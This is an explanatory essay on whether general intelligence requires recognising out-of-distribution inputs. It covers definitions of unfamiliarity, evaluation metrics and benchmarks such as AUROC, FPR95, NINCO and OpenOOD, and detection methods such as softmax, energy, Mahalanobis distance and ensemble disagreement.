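# Does general intelligence in machine learning systems require recognising out-of-distribution inputs?

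## What does recognising an unfamiliar input mean, and in what sense could it be necessary?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) recognition is the ability of a machine learning system to detect that an input or situation is unlike its training data. Most such systems today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A trained network returns an output for any input of the right format, even if the examples contained nothing similar, and it often assigns as much confidence to its answer on a strange input as on a familiar one. Engineers mostly treat this as a reliability problem, but it also bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means competence across the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can do. People can often tell when a problem is beyond their knowledge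 or skill. Apart from reliability, there is the question of whether a system that could not do this would count as generally intelligent, or could ever become so.

An image classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs outputs two probabilities that add up to one, say 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat". If it is shown an aeroplane, it cannot output "neither", so it labels the aeroplane a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to explain why this happens. Training rewarded the network for finding features that separate cats from dogs, and the network will respond to an aeroplane that happens to have one of those features. Training did not reward it for learning what separates animals from aircraft.

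The photographs came from a source with particular breeds, cameras, backgrounds and lighting conditions. Statisticians model such a source as a probability distribution over pairs of an input X and a label Y, and the training set is a finite sample from it. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) apply this strictly to the cats and dogs, counting a breed missing from the training photographs as out-of-distribution. An out-of-distribution input can therefore fall in a gap within the training distribution as well as beyond its edges.

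Researchers usually divide out-of-distribution inputs into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right labels stay within the known set, as with a cartoon of a cat. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the system was never taught, such as aeroplanes, so no available label is right. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers generally use covariate shift to test whether a model still answers correctly, and semantic shift to test whether it can refuse to answer.

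OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs are similar to it and hard to detect (a fox, for the cat-and-dog classifier), while far-OOD inputs such as the aeroplane should be easier. Because inputs can be similar in appearance or in meaning, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates visual from semantic similarity. A furry slipper may look very like a cat without being close to one in meaning, while a line drawing of a wolf is close in meaning to a dog but may look little like the training images.

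### Four abilities

The same classifier helps to pull apart four things that discussions of the subject often run together.

OOD recognition is the ability to detect that the aeroplane or the cartoon is unlike the training photographs. OOD generalisation is the ability to answer "cat" to the cartoon, whether or not the system notices anything odd. Error detection means predicting whether the system's own answer is wrong, whatever the cause. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, so about 80% of the pictures labelled with 80% confidence should have the right label.

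Recognition and error detection give different verdicts in half of the simplest cases.

| Input | Label the classifier gives | Is it OOD? | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of a familiar breed | Dog | No | No |
| Dog of a familiar breed, curled up like a cat | Cat | No | Yes |
| Cartoon of a cat | Cat | Yes | No |
| Aeroplane | Dog | Yes | Yes |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the cartoon but not the curled-up dog, and a perfect error detector would do the reverse. Which one a user wants depends on how they will use the answer.

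Calibration is looser still, because it is a property of a whole set of answers. A classifier that assigns 50% to every picture in an even mix of cats and dogs is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish any picture from another. A model can also be well calibrated on familiar inputs and poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Valdenegro-Toro repeated an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that uses increasingly corrupted test images. Ideally confidence would fall with accuracy, but the gap between the two grew with the corruption for several methods of estimating uncertainty. In a more recent example from Valdenegro-Toro's notes, Borszukovszki and colleagues showed the vision-language model Claude a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto at increasing levels of blur and asked where it was. The answers went from the correct bridge to Kyoto in general and then to Lake Como in Italy, while the stated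 confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

Psychologists use a broader term, metacognition, for knowledge of one's own cognition, and they divide it into monitoring and control. Monitoring means judging how well one's thinking is going, and control means acting on that judgement, such as by looking again, asking for help or giving up. A score that rises when the classifier receives an aeroplane is a crude form of monitoring. Abstention (declining to answer, or passing the picture to a person) is a form of control. Each can exist without the other. A classifier can send every tenth picture to a human reviewer without monitoring anything, or compute an accurate score that no later step uses.

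### What counts as outside the distribution?

So far "a different source" has served as the definition of an out-of-distribution input, but it is less precise than it looks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the detection task "notoriously ill-defined", and the phrase "outside the distribution" has at least four competing meanings.

One definition calls an input unfamiliar when its probability density p(x) is low under the training distribution, meaning that the distribution produces few samples near it. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) uses a simple example to show that data from another source can have a higher average log-density than the training data. Let the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the other source follow a much narrower bell curve with the same mean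 and standard deviation ε. Under the training density, log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2. The average of x² is 1 for the training source and ε² for the narrow one. With ε = 0.1, the average log-density is about −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the foreign data, so the definition treats the foreign data as more familiar. It can also wrongly label training data as unfamiliar. A rare kind of dog can lie in a low-density region of the training distribution and still belong to it, which makes it an outlier but not OOD.

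*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises the more basic objection that whether a picture has low density depends partly on how it is stored. The same picture can be stored in many ways without losing information. Switching between them stretches some regions of the space, which lowers the density there, and squeezes others, which raises it. Under weak assumptions, some reversible re-encoding even gives every point the same density, so that no point is less probable than any other.

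Unfamiliarity can also be defined geometrically, without probability. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). Predicting inside the hull of the training data is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. Many people expect neural networks to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation almost never happens with realistic data. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points, unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about eleven trillion points. ImageNet, a standard image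 collection, has about a million training images, and a colour photograph in it has roughly 150,000 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues then tested real data in the internal representation of a trained network, where the hull might be expected to be more useful because the classes separate neatly. They kept a random selection of the representation's 512 dimensions and counted how many ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. These test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and networks classify them well. A detector that defined unfamiliar inputs as those outside the hull would therefore flag almost every input.

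*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a second network to compress the activity of their 128-unit last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space the great majority of test pictures lay inside the hull. Even there, hull membership was a poor guide to whether the network would be right, and closeness to individual training examples was a better one. Like density, hull membership depends on how one represents the data.

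Inputs can also lie outside the hull in different ways. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for points beyond the data in directions along which the data already vary, and introduces "hyperpolation" for points in a direction along which the data don't vary at all. A classifier trained only on grey photographs must hyperpolate when given a colour one, since no mixture of greys, however extreme, produces red.

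The remaining two ideas are a new class and a different generating process. "New class" is the clearest of the four when the list of classes is fixed, but it doesn't cover the cartoon cat, and it makes novelty depend on how finely the classes are divided. Because of this, some researchers have moved to failure detection, which *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes as labelling an input OOD if the model misclassifies it and in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly. This is practical, but it makes OOD recognition the same as error detection by definition. A model that improves then has fewer unfamiliar inputs simply because it makes fewer mistakes, which makes it hard to use this definition to ask whether competence depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs.

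Under the broadest definition, which is also the textbook one, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different generating process than the training data. Data from a new camera or from next year would qualify. In the bell-curve example, a value of 0.05 could have come from either source, so a single input may not reveal which process produced it. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this "difference-in-distribution" definition as ambiguous and replace it with four types of OOD data, called transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Their practical concern is that a method may succeed on one type and lead readers to believe that the general problem has become easier.

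For general intelligence, the relevant ability is telling when training provides a poor basis for the response the system is about to make. None of the four definitions quite captures this. New classes and changed sources are common causes of the problem and are useful in experiments, but failing to notice a different camera is hardly a gap in intelligence if the change affects none of the answers.

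### Models trained on much of the web

Everyone knows what the cat-and-dog classifier was trained on. The training data of large language models, and of vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, cannot be listed so briefly. It may well include aeroplanes, cartoon cats and drawings of wolves, since all are common on the web. Lin and colleagues add that most leading vision-language models are closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly novel picture was in the training data. And because these models work with open-ended language instead of a fixed list of labels, "a class it was never taught" is no longer a clear notion.

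One response is to train a small model on data whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a language model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so misspelt words are almost certainly new to the model. However, the result concerns only a toy model.

Another response is to redefine "out-of-distribution" (OOD). CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, becomes a classifier when a user types in a list of class names. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that for CLIP, a picture is OOD if it fits no name on the user's list, regardless of what data CLIP learned from. If the user typed "cat" and "dog", a picture of an aeroplane is OOD even if the training data contained many aeroplanes.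 Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) use a similar definition in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* for language models that work as specialised agents, where a request is in-distribution if it falls within the job the operator assigned.

Keeping a model to an assigned scope is a sensible engineering problem, but it is different from getting the model to recognise what it doesn't know. A customer-service agent that declines a chemistry question is following a restriction someone set, and it may know the chemistry perfectly well. A model's ability to keep to an assigned scope is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise the limits of its own competence. Because nobody can inspect the training distribution of a web-trained model, it makes more sense to ask whether an input is beyond the model's knowledge than whether it falls outside that distribution.

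### What "necessary" could mean

The statement that general intelligence requires OOD recognition can make three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The definitional claim is that recognising unfamiliar inputs is part of what "general intelligence" means. On this view, a system that matched people on every other task but answered nonsense questions as confidently as sensible ones would not count as generally intelligent, however useful it was. No experiment could settle whether this view is right, because the dispute is about the concept and which definition of AGI we have reason to adopt.

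The attainment claim is causal. It holds that a system cannot reach general competence, or keep it as the world changes, without recognising unfamiliar inputs. One possible reason is that the system needs to learn from them. Yang and colleagues point out that work on novelty detection treats novel examples as material to learn from, and a system that cannot pick them out may lack a signal for when to learn. Another possible reason is that habitual responses to unfamiliar situations might tend to be disastrous. Unlike the definitional claim, the attainment claim could be refuted by a single generally competent system that lacks the ability. Its defenders also have to explain why nothing could substitute for recognition, such as training so broad that few situations remain unfamiliar.

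The safety claim is that a system that can't recognise unfamiliar inputs is too dangerous to deploy. This is usually what technical researchers mean when they call the ability necessary. Yang and colleagues begin their survey with a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. The example is persuasive about safety, but it doesn't involve general intelligence. A narrow program that reads skin scans may badly need the ability without being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system might lack the ability and still be intelligent, even though it would be too dangerous to use in a power station. The safety claim can therefore be true while the definitional and attainment claims are both false, so an argument for the safety claim is not enough to establish either of the others.

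None of the three claims requires perfect recognition. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which look very different. The network's uncertainty separated most of the clothes from most of the digits, but it was very low for a few garments. If "necessary" meant never being fooled, that network would fail the requirement, and so would anyone who has been confidently wrong about something new. The sensible version of each claim requires only an adequate degree of the ability, and how much is adequate is open to debate.

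A necessary ability also doesn't have to be a separate component. One of the simplest OOD detectors uses only the highest class probability that the classifier already produces, and Li and colleagues, who are severe critics of the method, grant that it remains competitive on standard tests. A more capable system might have no identifiable detector and show the ability only in its behaviour, for example by slowing down, asking a question or trying something reversible first when an input is unfamiliar.

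## How is the ability measured?

Most research measures a narrow technical version of OOD recognition, called OOD detection. A detector scores each input and flags it as OOD when the score crosses a threshold. In the examples here, a high score means "familiar", so the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. The standard test uses two datasets, one of familiar inputs not used in training and one of unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter scores both sets and checks how well the scores separate them.

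For example, a classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of animal might be shown eight pictures, four of them from the same source as its training data. Each picture's score is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

| Score | Picture | Familiar? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Photo of a known animal | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | Photo of a known animal | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | Photo of a known animal | Yes | No |
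| 0.6 | Cartoon of a known animal | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | Aeroplane | No | No |
| 0.4 | Photo of a known animal | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Bicycle | No | No |
| 0.2 | Teapot | No | No |

### Telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of familiar inputs the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. This example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The familiar pictures at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all four unfamiliar ones, while the one at 0.4 scores higher than only two, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

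That sounds good, but a user has to pick a threshold. To accept all four familiar pictures, the threshold can be no higher than 0.4, and the detector then also accepts the cartoon and the aeroplane. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. With only four familiar pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so FPR95 is 50%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists similar numbers for a real detector called OpenMax, with an AUROC of 86.9% and an FPR95 of 48.1%. The familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

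FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which inputs count as positives. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts familiar inputs as positives, as above, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unfamiliar ones. Under the second convention, the threshold has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and a false positive is a familiar input that the detector flags. Catching all four unfamiliar pictures in the table means flagging every picture with a score up to 0.6. That includes one familiar picture in four, so FPR95 is 25% instead of 50% for the same detector. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

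Throwing away 5% of good inputs is also too much for many uses. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), who work with food-sorting machines, propose in *ICONIC-444* to measure detectors at the threshold that keeps 99% of good inputs (FPR99). This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. When the unfamiliar inputs were non-food objects such as glass and stones, OpenMax beat ATS on AUROC (90% against 86%) and on FPR95 (36% against 49%). On FPR99, ATS did better, letting through 68% of the objects while OpenMax let through 80%.

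Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This makes results easier to compare, but the scores don't show how many alarms would be false when such inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 1.8% of its alarms would be right, and whoever checks them may well stop. For half of the alarms to be right, the share of familiar inputs it flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

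Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so this measure does take rarity into account. But it reflects the mix in the test set, where unfamiliar inputs are far more common than 1 in 1,000. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests has 45,000 familiar pictures and 49,000 unfamiliar ones. With that mix, 95% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be right.

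### Errors, confidence and abstention

The AUROC for OOD recognition does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are right. To measure error detection, researchers can use the same scores but compare right answers with wrong ones. In the table, the right answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC for error detection is 0.81. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.875 for OOD recognition, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares.

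A detector can get better at separating known classes from new ones while getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, compared the highest class probability with Max-Logit, which uses the network's highest raw output before conversion to probabilities. Max-Logit was 0.7 points better at the first task but 2.8 points worse at the second. It ranked the new classes no lower than the highest class probability did. Its gain came from giving higher scores to pictures of known classes that the classifier had misclassified, which makes those errors harder to catch.

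Calibration needs a different kind of measure. The usual one, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. With two bins, the top four answers in the table have an average confidence of 0.75 and three of them are right, so the gap is zero. The bottom four have an average confidence of 0.35 and one is right, a gap of 0.10. The calibration error is 0.05. With a separate bin for every answer it would be 0.375, so the measure is only useful with many answers per bin.

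A low calibration error on familiar inputs is little evidence of OOD recognition. Krumpl and colleagues found very low errors, between 0.4% and 4.8%, for their food classifiers. Yet when they used the highest class probability as the detector's score, the detector accepted 61% of the non-food objects as food at the 95% setting.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the eight answers score 0.18. The score combines calibration with error detection. The classifier that assigns 50% to every cat and dog is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A poor score alone doesn't show which of the two abilities is weak.

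The natural measure for abstention is the risk-coverage curve. The system answers only the inputs with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the animal classifier answers only the two pictures it scores highest, coverage is 25% and risk is zero. At 50% coverage the risk is 25%, and at full coverage it is 50%. The curve measures error detection as a user would rely on it. However, a classifier that gets more answers right will also have a lower curve, even if it is no better at detecting its errors.

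Measuring OOD generalisation requires only a model's accuracy on inputs under covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues report that a standard network labels 76% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same classes, the network's accuracy on the combined set fell to 54%.

### Building a fair test set

Even a perfect metric is no help if the test inputs aren't unfamiliar in the way they are meant to be. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found little agreement on which datasets to use. Some researchers had tuned their methods on the same outliers they then used for testing. Others used shrunken pictures with visible resizing artefacts, which a detector could pick up regardless of the pictures' content.

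OpenOOD v1.5 attempts to standardise the procedure. It uses four datasets, two from CIFAR and two from ImageNet, and pairs each with a group of near-OOD sets and a group of far-OOD sets. It removes pictures that overlap with the CIFAR classes and sets aside separate outliers for tuning. Methods that train on outliers are given ones from classes that don't appear in the test. The first version of OpenOOD allowed such an overlap, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The CIFAR sets are sorted into near and far by the content of the pictures, but ImageNet has too many classes for that, so its sets are sorted by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder in the ImageNet tests partly because the sets were sorted by difficulty.

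The most serious flaw in the older ImageNet tests was contamination, meaning that their "unfamiliar" pictures contained objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common "unfamiliar" sets. They found such objects in 59.5% of the clear cases in Places, a collection of scenes, and 57% of those in Species, a collection of organisms. Some classes overlapped, such as "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay", and some pictures happened to include a known object, such as an aeroplane in the sky.

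Contaminating an out-of-distribution test with objects from known classes penalises good classifiers. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and its confidence was counted as a mistake. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it got credit for rejecting the picture. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false positives contained known objects.

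To fix this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) and checked every picture themselves. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 uses both NINCO and an older set called SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the clear cases in SSB-hard. A detector that rightly accepted those pictures would have an FPR95 of about 40%. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 33% for a strong classifier with its best detector, which suggests that the detector got this lower score partly by rejecting pictures of things the classifier had learned.

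Most of NINCO's pictures come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content, and a detector could react to the style instead of the content. ImageNet-OOD separates semantic from covariate shift by taking new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes come. Yang and colleagues removed any class that contains a standard class or falls within one ("frozen dessert" contains "ice cream"). They also removed all organisms, because the labels for living things are inconsistent, and classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin. This left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

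The apparent advances mostly disappeared once most of the difference in style was removed. On an earlier set, three newer detectors had beaten the highest-probability baseline by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD the differences were 0.7, 0 and −0.3. Two newer detectors also reacted to a harmless change in framing. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence, but the detectors, which had ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures, ranked the zoomed version above only about 61% of them.

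OpenOOD v1.5 addresses the same problem with a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector should accept blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as familiar. On this test, the AUROC of most detectors on near-OOD ImageNet sets fell by more than 10 points. Whether this is the right standard depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know when the camera has changed would want the blurred pictures flagged.

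### Newer benchmarks

Krumpl and colleagues point out that NINCO is small and that many modern networks train on ImageNet-21K, so those networks may already have seen the "new" classes in ImageNet-OOD. Their own dataset, ICONIC-444, uses no images from the web. It contains 3.1 million pictures of 444 kinds of small object, from wheat grains to broken glass, which they photographed in free fall with the same camera and lighting. The unfamiliar inputs include other foods, non-food objects, unrelated photographs and simulated camera faults. Because the food and non-food pictures share a source, a detector can't separate them by camera or background.

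Rozumnyi and colleagues found unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet itself. A relabelling project had been unable to assign 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one using reverse image search and a language model's description. They found that 655 clearly showed something outside the classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The 655 pictures form Fi-ImageNet-1k. They were collected in the same way as the familiar pictures, so a detector should not be able to separate the two by source. With one strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each set, FPR95 was 17% on NINCO, 19% on ImageNet-OOD and 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The last figure needs some care because human labellers had already mistaken these pictures for a known class,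 which makes them harder than most unfamiliar pictures.

The opposite mistake is to count a class the model has learned as unfamiliar. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced a detector's AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, to a test that treated memos as unfamiliar although the document classifier had been trained on them. Retraining the classifier without memos raised the AUROC on the same test to 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs of this mistake. Only one pair was flagged, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair.

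Researchers are also extending the approach to agents. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, such as delayed observations and a stuck actuator, mainly in a simulated lunar landing. It also tracks how long a detector takes to respond, which matters because a correct alarm may come too late to help.

### Inputs that nobody foresaw

In all of these benchmarks, someone chose the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that there is no way to sample at random from the concepts that might turn up in use. Ordinary statistics can't correct for this, because a margin of error only covers chance in which pictures of a given sort were included. For a set of 655 pictures, that margin is under 4 points on FPR95. Across the test sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, the FPR95 of the same classifier, again with the best detector for each set,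 ranged from 1.2% on plants to 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Nobody can tell which of these figures applies to the next unfamiliar input, because that depends on what the input is, which is unknown by assumption.

Averages hide the same problem within a single set. One detector that did very well on NINCO overall accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, probably because they look like the sea lions it was trained on, and 84% of the doughnuts. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for every class and for 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic pictures. Another detector with a good average accepted every plain black, white and grey picture, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

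Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably between benchmarks either. GRAM was the best of 22 methods on ICONIC-444, with an average AUROC of 96% against 81% for the highest-probability baseline. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, where GRAM scored 59% and the baseline 88%. Software differences probably don't explain this, since Krumpl and colleagues took their detectors from the OpenOOD library.

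Tuning on known outliers adds a further bias. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* warns that tests with only two datasets can give optimistic results, because the outliers used to develop a detector may differ from those that appear in use. It proposes adding a third dataset so that the test outliers differ from those used in development. OpenOOD v1.5 also uses separate outliers for tuning, but for ImageNet they come from a collection that also supplies one of the test sets, so the two may still share features. Similarity between training and test outliers can also affect results. In the CIFAR-100 tests, a method trained on outliers had the highest AUROC on near-OOD inputs, 88%, and one of the two near-OOD sets closely resembled its training outliers. On far-OOD inputs, which did not closely resemble them, its AUROC was 81%, lower than that of several methods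 trained without outliers.

All this makes failures more informative than successes. GRAM, the best detector on ICONIC-444, accepts 58% of cigarette butts in a test where the known classes are all kinds of almond, so it clearly lacks something that people have. Passing every existing benchmark would show that a detector recognises the kinds of novelty that benchmark builders thought to include, but general intelligence would also have to cope with the kinds they left out.

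## How do neural networks detect unfamiliar inputs, and how well?

A detector needs a score that is usually higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Researchers have computed this score from a classifier's output, the activity of its inner layers, disagreement between several networks, and separate models of the training data. Most of these methods don't change the classifier, so a user can add them to a network that someone else trained.

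### Scores from the classifier's output

For each class, the last layer of a classifier produces a raw number, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a score, expecting it to be lower for inputs that fit none of the classes. This maximum softmax probability takes almost no computation, and researchers still use it as the baseline that a new method has to outperform.

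But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one picture the logits (2, 1, 0) and another (6, 5, 4). For the first picture, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. For the second picture, every exponential is e⁴ (about 55) times larger, and so is their sum, so the top probability is still about 0.67.

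The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the familiarity score is −E, the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is about 2.4 for the first picture and 6.4 for the second. A threshold of 4 would flag only the first picture, while no threshold on the softmax probability could separate them. The two scores can also rank pictures in opposite orders. A picture with logits (3, 0, 0) has a top probability of 0.91 and a log-sum-exp of 3.1. Softmax therefore rates it as more familiar than the second picture, with logits (6, 5, 4), but energy rates it as less familiar.

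If two pictures have the same top logit, the more ambiguous one gets the higher energy score. The logits (6, 5, 4) score 6.4 and (6, 0, 0) only 6.0, although the classifier is much surer of its label for the second picture. Someone who wanted to catch wrong answers would prefer the opposite ranking. Training also doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the logits, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit. Only experiments can therefore show whether familiar inputs get higher logits.

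Newer scores often beat the softmax baseline. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three far-OOD sets. The energy score had an average AUROC of 89%, against 85% for the softmax baseline, and let through fewer unfamiliar pictures, with an FPR95 of 38% against 51%. But OpenMax, which dates from 2016 like the baseline, matched the energy score's AUROC and had a lower FPR95 of 34%, so newer scores are not always better than older ones.

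### Distance in feature space

Just before the logits, a classifier summarises the input as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, its features. Inputs of the same class tend to cluster in this feature space, which suggests measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster. Kimin Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the average feature vector μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary within classes. For an input with features h, the squared distance to class c is

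d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the familiarity score is −min_c d_c(x).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and another, uncorrelated feature has a standard deviation of 10. An input 5 units from the class average on the first feature alone has a squared distance of 25. If the 5 units are on the second feature instead, the squared distance is only 0.25, because familiar inputs often vary by that much.

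The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one, where the user chooses k. It works without assuming that the clusters have a particular shape, but it needs a lot of memory for a dataset like ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures.

On the same ResNet-50 tests, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 74%. It did well on close-up textures (90%) and badly on nature photographs from iNaturalist (64%). A relative version, which subtracts the distance to the mean of all the training data, raised the average AUROC to 86%.

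More recent work has repaired much of this weakness. Mahalanobis++, by Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein (2025), first rescales every feature vector to length 1. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, added the variation between the distances to different classes:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

A low S indicates a familiar input. An input from a known class should be close to that class and far from most others, so its distances vary widely, while an unfamiliar input may be about equally far from all of them. For example, S is −2.2 for distances of 2, 10 and 12, and 2.5 for distances of 8, 9 and 10. Lee and Kang call this score VarRatio, and it has no constant to tune. It beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, and its AUROC averaged 89% over 11 ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar datasets, two near and three far.

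### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The data push them towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones they are freer to differ. The usual measure of disagreement among M networks is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

where p_m holds the probabilities from network m, p̄ is their average, and H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. If two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, the average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each network has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves a disagreement of 0.71.

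This separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single softmax output mixes. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the picture is ambiguous, so more training data would not help. If the training data did not settle the answer, the uncertainty is epistemic, which is the kind an unfamiliar input should produce.

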